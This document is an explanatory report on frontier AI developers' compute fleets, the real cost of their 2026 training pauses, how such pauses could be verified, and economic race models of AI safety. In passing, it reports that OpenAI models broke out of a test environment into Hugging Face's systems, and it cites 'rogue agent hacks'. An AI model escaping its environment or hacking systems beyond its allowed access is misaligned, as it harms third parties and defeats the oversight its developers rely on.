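# Compute advantage and the ability of AI developers to slow down

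## What it means for an AI developer to slow down

Frontier developers are companies, or divisions of companies, that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. There are only a handful of them, and they train on very unequal amounts of hardware. The best-equipped are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training for safety reasons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies also asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the whole field if necessary.

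Whether a company can slow down without being overtaken depends partly on its compute, the computing capacity it uses to research, train and run AI models. A company with much more compute than its rivals might pause and still be ahead when it resumes. It might also see no reason to pause, or pause in a way that outsiders couldn't confirm.

### Compute and what it goes on

Compute comes from AI chips, which companies install by the hundred thousand in data centers. Most of the calculations in training and running a model can be done in parallel, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that AI chips do parallel work far more efficiently than ordinary processors.

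The chips come in several makes and generations, so a bare count of them means little. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that estimates how much compute each developer uses, converts them all into H100-equivalents, one unit being the capacity of a single H100 chip from Nvidia:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak speed ÷ the H100's peak speed)

Speed here is the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can perform each second, which for the H100 is 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, so an Indiana campus with some 700,000 of them has roughly 470,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a company with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the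 same time. These chip speeds are theoretical, and the work a fleet actually does also depends on memory, the links between chips and idle time.

AI developers use compute for four kinds of work. Pretraining is the first large stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards it for good results. Much of the computing at this stage consists of running the model to produce those attempts. Experiments include running small-scale trials, generating artificial training data, and building entire models that the company never releases. Inference is running a trained model, for customers or for the company's own staff. From here on, "research compute" means compute used for experiments and training, but not for serving customers.

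The training runs that produce finished models account for a small part of what AI developers spend on research compute. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes the same estimate for two much smaller Chinese developers that had just gone public, and finds shares of 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax.

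The figures cover only three companies and measure spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the final run's share of computation is probably higher than its share of spending. But the size of a final run is a poor measure of how much other research a developer is doing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* points out that GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. In the same year, OpenAI expected its research compute bill to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

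The balance between research and customers varies too. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between them. Anthropic spent roughly $4.1 billion on research compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. The gap widened in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research computing and infrastructure and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to the stock-market filing figures in Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) gives $8.945 billion for compute and infrastructure in the same half-year. By either figure, research took a much larger share, so a company in Anthropic's position could in principle stop a great deal of activity, but much of it would continue if the company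 stopped only one part.

### What companies stop when they pause

A pause means stopping a specified activity for some period. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. News reports use "pause" for very different decisions, which differ most in how much they let competitors gain on the developer.

A developer that withholds a release gives up almost none of its lead. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had no plan to release an internal model called Model 2, apparently stronger than its top model Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. By the end of November it had paused the general release of all new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company that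 does this loses sales, which in time leaves it less money for chips, but its research can continue without delay. Rivals may even be worse off, because they learn from the leader's models. Denain and Wu describe competitors training on a frontier model's output or studying its behavior to work out how its developer built it, and both are much harder when the model is only used internally. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use could therefore widen its lead while accurately telling the public that it has paused.

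A developer that delays a pretraining run loses research time, though how much is debatable. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). That is a fair description of the calendar delay, since the next model will presumably arrive about six weeks later, but the loss looks smaller in terms of compute. If final runs take between a tenth and a quarter of research spending, most research continues regardless, and the developer can use the chips reserved for the delayed run for experiments or reinforcement learning in the meantime. Some of that work may make the eventual run better. Competitors therefore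 gain up to six weeks on one model and probably less on everything else.

Pausing reinforcement learning mainly delays the models closest to release. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, after its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for customers. When the statement appeared on August 18, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and product work also continued. A halt like this gives competitors time on the current generation of models, but it delays the next generation much less, because pretraining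 and many experiments can continue.

A company can also wait for a while after finishing a model before using it in its own research. The wait matters because developers use their models to help build the next ones, and each better model may speed up the work on its successor. The extreme case is full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models without human guidance. Anthropic has said it will try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research aimed at making future ones more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step toward a speed limit.

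Staff still have the previous model during the waiting period, so the time a company loses depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose the new model would make the work 20% faster. In 14 days with the old model, the company does what would have taken a little under 12 days with the new one, so it loses a bit more than two days. If the new model doubled the pace, the company would lose seven. A waiting period therefore causes little delay as long as each model is only a modest help to research, but the delay grows when new models speed up research a lot, which is the situation the waiting period is meant for.

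Only a developer that stops all frontier research loses a full week to its rivals for every week the slowdown lasts. It could still serve customers with existing models, but rivals that kept working would close the gap at their normal speed. None of the 2026 decisions described above went this far. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and safe development is possible. It adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt that safe development is possible.

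### Renting chips and belonging to their owner

An AI developer doesn't necessarily own the compute it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI are parts of larger companies that own chips and allot each lab a share.

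An AI lab's share of its parent company's compute can be well below the total. Google told investors that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as the recommender systems that pick which videos and advertisements people see. Epoch AI guesses in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that DeepMind gets slightly under half of Google's total. Meta also splits its chips between its AI lab and the recommender systems behind its feeds and advertising.

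A parent company that owns its chips has already paid for them, and if its AI lab pauses training, it can use them for recommendation systems or rent them out. The company then loses the value of what the lab would have achieved, minus what the chips earn elsewhere.

A developer that rents compute has signed for capacity years ahead. Cloud companies spend enormous sums on buildings and chips before a customer can use them, and they want a guarantee that the customer won't leave. Their contracts therefore set a minimum payment, which the customer owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic has committed at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft on terms like these, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays this over years, as the clouds deliver the capacity. Most of Anthropic's own customers have no such obligation, and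 many can cut their usage with little or no notice.

Some contracts are easier to leave. Anthropic rents data centers from SpaceX, the parent of a competitor, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Even this clause doesn't help with a six-week pause, because the notice period is longer than the pause. Some renters may also become owners, since Anthropic now plans data centers of its own, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

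A developer that stops training on rented chips can use them to serve customers instead of leaving them idle, if it has the demand. Moving compute from serving customers to research can be harder. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also run on services that their cloud partners host, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developer may not control those chips and so may be unable to switch them to research.

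### Affordability, motive and verification

Any claim that a developer could slow down, or has slowed down, runs together three questions that have separate answers.

A developer has the resources to slow down if it can stop the named activity for the stated time, pay its bills, and still hold a position it is content with afterwards. Compute matters most here, along with cash and the size of the developer's lead over the next one, measured in compute, capability or months.

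A developer that is able to pause still needs a reason to do so. In August, OpenAI gave two reasons: the Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that an upcoming model might cross its own threshold for critical hacking ability. Anthropic said that it wanted better security and alignment (making models behave as intended) before training the next generation, and that no incident had prompted its November delay.

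There are also reasons not to pause that can apply to rich and poor companies alike. In a LessWrong comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, RogerDearnaley gives the usual one with illustrative numbers. If a company thinks things have about an 80% chance of going well when it builds advanced AI quickly, and only 60% when a rival does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. The logic holds, but it depends on the 20-point difference, which is the company's own estimate of how much more careful it is than its rival, and each competitor can make a similar estimate in its own favor.

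To verify a slowdown, others need to know that the activity stopped and that it would otherwise have gone ahead. The second is harder to establish. Another commenter in the same thread, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be spending the interval on later training stages, as it would have done anyway. A reply suggested that an insider would blow the whistle on a fake slowdown. That possibility offers some protection against an outright lie, but not much if the announcement is true and the developer had already planned a gap in its schedule.

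Outsiders currently have little evidence for judging whether a developer has slowed down. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI often has to infer capacity from electrical power and spending. Its estimates for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranged from about 1 million to about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Even an exact count would not show how the chips were used in a given week. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Developers could place outside evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's, as Anthropic has begun to do. To confirm a pause, the evaluators would need to see the plans for training runs made before the announcement and be free to report on them.

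A credible pause, then, is one that others have reason to believe the developer will carry out, and that they can check.

Alder and Birch are hypothetical rival AI developers. Alder has three times Birch's compute and is eight months ahead. It announces that it will start no pretraining for two months. Even if Birch works at full speed during that time, Alder will still be about six months ahead. But Alder finished a pretraining run last week and would not have been ready to start another until spring anyway. It has moved its chips to reinforcement learning, so its data centers draw as much power as before and its cloud bill has not changed. Birch's managers cannot tell whether Alder has given anything up, so they assume it has not and start their own next run on schedule.

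## How large the compute gaps are and how they have moved

Alder's threefold advantage over Birch is about as large as the largest gap between the real companies. In December 2025, OpenAI used about 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI, the smallest of the top five developers by compute. OpenAI used about 46% more than Anthropic and about 10% more than Google DeepMind, though the 10% gap is too small to be certain. All five developers at least tripled their compute during 2025, so the December figures are already out of date.

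### The five fleets in December 2025

Epoch AI gives a central estimate for each developer, in H100-equivalents, and an interval that it thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true figure:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
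| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million, a little under two-fifths of the AI compute then running worldwide.

Epoch AI makes these estimates by giving every uncertain input a range of values. A program draws a value from each range, calculates the size of the fleet, and repeats this many times. The median result is the central estimate, and the interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

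The inputs to these estimates vary a lot in quality. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates how many chips that much power could run, assuming that OpenAI's fleet has the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold each year and allowing up to two quarters for installation. The biggest uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment or also cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that it includes overheads, in which case the fleet would be just over a million chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million chips, which is close to the main power-based estimate.

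For Google DeepMind, whose parent owns the chips, the calculation starts from Google's whole fleet:

DeepMind's compute = chips Google owns × share in operation × DeepMind's share

1.58 million ≈ 4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46

The last factor, DeepMind's share of Google's compute, is largely guesswork. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the half that goes to Google's cloud business, mostly to serve business customers, and that DeepMind gets 57% of the other half. DeepMind's overall share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, and varying that share alone puts the estimate between about 1.1 million and about 2.3 million.

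The top two developers, OpenAI and DeepMind, can't be ranked because OpenAI's whole interval fits inside DeepMind's. If the two estimates are independent and their errors are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that DeepMind had the larger fleet.

The Anthropic estimate depends on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, taekim describes OpenAI promoting its lead, so if OpenAI distorted the figure, it presumably understated it. Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts and checks the result against Amazon data centers in Indiana and Mississippi that probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, not counting any other chips.

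Anthropic's interval also overlaps with OpenAI's, but here Epoch AI is almost certain that OpenAI was well ahead. Evidence from outside the model supports this, as OpenAI raised about 50% more money than Anthropic and its 2025 cloud bill was more than twice as large.

Meta's figure has the same weakness as DeepMind's. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 1.7 million were running, and Epoch AI calls its own range for the AI lab's share "vibe-sy". SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has disclosed how many chips are in its two Colossus data centers near Memphis. (Epoch AI's documentation has a slightly higher central figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000.)

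OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals also differ in what they include. Anthropic's total includes the compute that cloud partners use to serve its models, about a tenth of the whole, because Anthropic pays for it. OpenAI's total probably leaves out the equivalent chips at Microsoft. Removing that tenth from Anthropic's total raises OpenAI's advantage in compute that each company controls from 46% to about 63%.

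### From 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's power disclosures are the most reliable record of how a developer's computing fleet has grown. The company had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, so its power roughly tripled each year. Its compute grew faster, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 and then 1.74 million, because Nvidia's newer chips do more work per watt. The early power figures are heavily rounded (0.2 could be 0.15 or 0.25), but rounding can't account for compute growing about seventeenfold in two years.

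The other companies started from very different places. SpaceXAI's predecessor, xAI, was founded in 2023, and its first Colossus chips came online in September 2024. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. Renting an H100 then cost about $3 an hour, so that would have paid for an average of about 16,000 H100-equivalents over the year.

By the end of 2024 all five had substantial fleets, and the gaps then shifted in both directions:

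| Developer | December 2024 | December 2025 | Growth | OpenAI's multiple, 2024 | OpenAI's multiple, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5× | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8× | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7× | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0× | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 3.0× | 1.9 | 2.8 |

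Anthropic and SpaceXAI had the same amount of compute at the end of 2024, but a year later Anthropic had almost twice as much as SpaceXAI. OpenAI seems to have overtaken DeepMind for first place, but the interval for DeepMind's 2024 compute runs from 214,000 to 775,000, so DeepMind may never have been first.

How much Anthropic caught up with OpenAI in 2025 is less certain than it appears in the table. Epoch AI estimated the 2024 figure from Anthropic's cloud bill and the 2025 figure from the power figure in OpenAI's memo, and the two methods don't agree well. Measured by annual bills, the gap hardly changed: OpenAI outspent Anthropic by 2.7 to 1 in 2024 and 2.4 to 1 in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in 2025, which would raise the December figure more than the year's bill. It also uses many Google and Amazon chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. These are plausible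 explanations for the mismatch, but we can't tell from them how much of the gap Anthropic closed.

### Spending in 2026 and the crossover

Anthropic's compute bill has since risen sharply. It was about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and $5.6 billion in the second, according to Forlini. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it was nearly $10 billion in the third. The fourfold annual rate in that title is the longer trend, and the bill grew much faster between the first and third quarters. The equivalent rate for OpenAI is threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter.

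Suppose that compute grew at the same rates as spending, starting from the December 2025 estimates. After *t* years Anthropic would have 1.19 × 4^*t* million H100-equivalents and OpenAI 1.74 × 3^*t* million. OpenAI's multiple would shrink by a factor of 4/3 each year, and the two would be level when

*t* = ln(1.46) / ln(4/3) ≈ 1.3 years

That puts the crossover around April 2027. At the end of 2026, OpenAI would have about 5.2 million and Anthropic about 4.8 million, a difference of 10%.

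The crossover date depends heavily on the inputs. If Anthropic's compute grew by 3.5 times a year instead of four, the crossover would take two and a half years. If the true starting ratio was closer to the 2.4 in the cloud bills, it would take three years. If OpenAI's compute kept quadrupling, as it did in 2024 and 2025, OpenAI would stay 46% ahead for as long as both companies grew at that rate. OpenAI plausibly entered December 2026 with a lead somewhere between slight and substantial.

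Spending is only a proxy for capacity, mainly because companies pay very different prices for compute. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds $5.0 billion of short-term compute in Anthropic's quarterly figures. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, and pays more for it. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is also paying SpaceX a large premium. For a quarter, $10 billion rents about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at $2 per hour each, but only 1.5 million at $3.

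The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the crossover. If Anthropic's compute had followed the fourfold curve, it would have had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the middle of the third quarter, and could have afforded them only if they cost an average of about $1.60 an hour or less. Three-year contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 an hour in August 2025, but prices then rose by about 30% in early 2026. Anthropic's cheaper Google and Amazon chips lower its average cost, but it also buys so much expensive short-term compute that its real fleet was probably smaller than the curve implies.

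Capacity and spending can also diverge because better chips provide more compute per dollar over time, and because a full year's spending is a poor guide to the size of the fleet at year's end. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that chips' capacity for running AI agents grew faster than their 8-bit computing speed, which grew only 2.6-fold. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running models, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents may differ considerably in how much reinforcement learning they can do.

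Power forecasts avoid the price problem, and they point to a near tie between Anthropic and OpenAI. *AI: Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) puts Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May put both companies at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If both companies hit these targets, Anthropic will nearly catch up with OpenAI in 2026 but fall slightly further behind in 2027 without having overtaken it.

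OpenAI's and Anthropic's longer-range plans do not differ much in size either. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI raised its compute target from $600 billion to $856 billion between February and July. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, most of it on infrastructure. These totals may not cover the same years or costs. Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements as conditional or terminable, since some depend on a partner securing funding or buildings.

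Google's position in late 2026 is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than OpenAI's entire fleet in December 2025. Google rents TPUs to other companies, including Anthropic, so we can't tell from the shipments how much compute DeepMind gained.

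### Why the best models don't come from the biggest fleet

In November 2026 the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI led on capability, with Google close behind. The order of the top two depends on the test. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, although Fable was ahead on software engineering. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, roughly tied on the index in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra when Epoch AI graded them on tasks from its own staff's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

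The three developers with the most capable models also had the three largest compute fleets by Epoch AI's central estimates. Large amounts of compute therefore seem necessary to compete for the lead, but they poorly predict the ranking among the leaders. Anthropic is third in compute but ties for first or leads outright in capability. Meta had only about a sixth less compute than Anthropic in December 2025 and is still trying to catch up in capability.

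Old data explains some of the mismatch. Developers did much of the work on the autumn 2026 models during 2026, when Anthropic's fleet was growing quickly. If Anthropic's fleet was within 10% of the size of OpenAI's by the end of the year, little of the mismatch between the two companies is left to explain.

Anthropic also gives research a larger share of its compute, about 60% in 2025 by Epoch AI's spending figures, compared with half at OpenAI. At those shares, Anthropic's December fleet would provide roughly 0.7 million H100-equivalents for research and OpenAI's 0.9 million. OpenAI would then have about 20% more research compute than Anthropic, although it has 46% more compute in total. If OpenAI stayed at half, Anthropic could match its research compute by raising its own research share to 73%, and the costs in Anthropic's stock-market filing suggest that it reached about that level in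 the first half of 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how developers allocate compute. If Anthropic and its competitors all did this, outsiders could compare their research compute directly.

Even research compute is only one input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

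rate of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With equal labor, counting both people and AI agents, a developer with 46% more research compute would progress about 19% faster. A competitor could cancel that advantage with about 37% more effective labor, through better researchers, better ideas about what to test, or a better AI model. These figures depend on assumed exponents that nobody has measured well, but any model of this form gives diminishing returns to compute alone.

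How much compute contributes to faster AI research is disputed. METR, an independent evaluator, attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half if growth in research compute is counted as a separate cause. The two causes are hard to separate in practice because AI labor also runs on chips. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was recently doubling about every month.

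Google is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that compute decides the race. Its parent company's accounts are weak evidence that DeepMind had about a million H100-equivalents for research alone at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks it quite plausible that this was more than OpenAI had. Yet Google's models came third. This might be because DeepMind spreads its chips over more kinds of research, or because its ideas about language models were slightly worse, but the evidence doesn't settle which.

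A developer can also build better models first and gain compute as a result. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes better models. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, when OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion. (Anthropic counts sales through cloud platforms in full and OpenAI counts only its share, which exaggerates the difference.) Much of the growth came from coding agents, and Anthropic built its early ones when it had less compute than OpenAI.

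SpaceX's Colossus data centers grew to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. SpaceX rented about 280,000 of these to Anthropic and agreed to rent about the same number to Google from October, giving competitors computing capacity that SpaceXAI could have used to catch up.

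## What a lead buys and what a pause costs

A developer with more compute than its rivals can use the surplus to move faster, rent it out as SpaceX does, or take more care. Researchers have modeled the last option for more than a decade, and in the simplest models a leader can be more cautious the further ahead it is. But these models leave out the cost of chips, which a company still has to pay when it stops training.

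### How much caution a lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

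A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader is ahead of the next team by *D*, and both know it. The follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
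- It can undercut the leader by taking fewer precautions. To make up the gap, it has to go just below *s* − *D*. It then wins, with an expected payoff of about *s* − *D*.

The follower undercuts when *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, because its project is then more likely to succeed, but above that limit it loses the race. So it chooses

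*s* = *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of *D* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.6, the leader can hold a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If it tried 0.8, the follower could win with a level just under 0.5, which would be worth more to it than the 0.32 it would get by waiting. With the same lead and *e* = 1, the leader can hold only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. To be completely safe, the leader needs a lead at least as large as *e*.

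Extra competitors raise the chance of disaster because they shrink the leader's typical lead. If teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). At full enmity, the chance of disaster is therefore 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

Several of the model's assumptions fail for real developers. They don't run one race with one finish, and they can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. They don't know *D*, because their rivals' best models may be internal. A losing developer can also cause a disaster. Perhaps most importantly, the leader in the model gains nothing from being further ahead than it needs to be, whereas a real company can sell every improvement.

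In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the best model is ahead of safety research. In one possible outcome, the follower races the whole time, while the leader runs ahead for a while and then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up.

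Whether firms race or slow down depends on how the danger of racing compares with the profit from it. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Slowing to that pace would cut growth by 10 percentage points, so two firms that start level are better off slowing down together only if racing carries a disaster risk of about 10% a year or more. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, they may race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. Mutual racing stops being a stable outcome only when the risk is high.

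The two models have opposite implications for secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster is more likely when developers know one another's capabilities, because a close follower can see that cutting corners on safety would win the race. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes slowing down harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. Their model seems closer to the current situation, in which developers train successive AI systems and react to one another.

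There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they are ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. The unsafe move also paid more but raised the chance of a setback at the end. Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe move more often than players who were ahead. A player's odds of choosing the unsafe move rose by 80 to 90% if the opponent had just chosen it.

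This weakly supports the idea that a lead makes people more careful. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analysis after their planned hypotheses failed, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. On average, winners had also played unsafe more often than losers, so the careful players often did not end up in front.

### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

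A lead in compute is something a developer buys, so its size depends partly on what each company pays. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and split it between performance and safety. Performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and a disaster hurts everyone. The result depends on the "safety tax", the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one:

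performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

odds of a safe outcome = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β determine how quickly output grows with extra compute. A high θ means that more capable systems are much harder to make safe, so the safety tax is high.

Suppose compute becomes cheaper for everyone and each developer doubles both kinds of spending. With α and β both at 0.5, the odds of a safe outcome change by a factor of 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). If θ is 0.5, the odds improve by 19%. If θ is 1.5, they get 16% worse, because the extra performance adds more risk than the extra safety removes. In general, cheaper compute helps identical developers only if θ is less than α/β, and nobody has measured θ for frontier AI.

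A small discount on compute for a single developer often reduces safety, because the developer uses it to compete harder and its rival cuts corners to keep up. A very large discount makes a safe outcome almost certain, because the rival can no longer compete and the favored developer can spend its cheap compute on safety instead of performance.

Giving the discount to the most careful developer can backfire too. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the discount helps when one developer takes safety seriously and its rival thinks safety is trivially easy. If the favored developer is only somewhat more careful, the rival may respond by dropping precautions, and the total risk can rise. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically at many test points, so these results describe how it behaves and aren't general proofs.

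OpenAI's 46% compute advantage over Anthropic in December 2025 was far too small to make Anthropic give up. On this model, there is little reason to think an advantage of that size would make either company more careful.

### From compute to months

We can convert a compute gap into time by asking how long the smaller fleet would take to grow to the larger one's current size:

months = 12 × ln(ratio of the two fleets) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

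Epoch AI's December 2025 estimates give these margins for OpenAI:

| Rival | OpenAI's multiple | Months, at fourfold growth | Months, at the rival's own 2025 growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.46 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.75 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| SpaceXAI | 2.83 | 9.0 | 11.3 |

A lead in compute amounts to little time because everyone's compute is growing so fast. A company with nearly three times as much compute as its rival is only nine months ahead if the rival's compute quadruples every year.

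These months measure chip deliveries, though, and are a poor guide to how far apart the companies' models are. Anthropic was about three months behind OpenAI in compute, and within a year its models were as good or better. A training pause doesn't reduce a compute lead, because new chips keep arriving during the pause. The developer does lose research time, and extra compute makes that up slowly. By the formula Tadepalli used, 46% more research compute makes research about 19% faster. If a developer with that advantage stopped all research for six weeks, it would need about seven months to make up the lost time. OpenAI's advantage in research compute over Anthropic was closer to 20%, and with that it would need about 16 months.

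Compute is more useful for protecting a capability lead that a developer already has. Alder, the hypothetical developer with three times Birch's compute, is eight months ahead. By the same formula, Birch works at about 60% of Alder's pace, so if Alder stopped completely, Birch would need about 13 months to do the work Alder did in eight and catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) relies on a similar estimate for countries from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that estimate, the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but its rival would take about a year to catch up if the leader halted.

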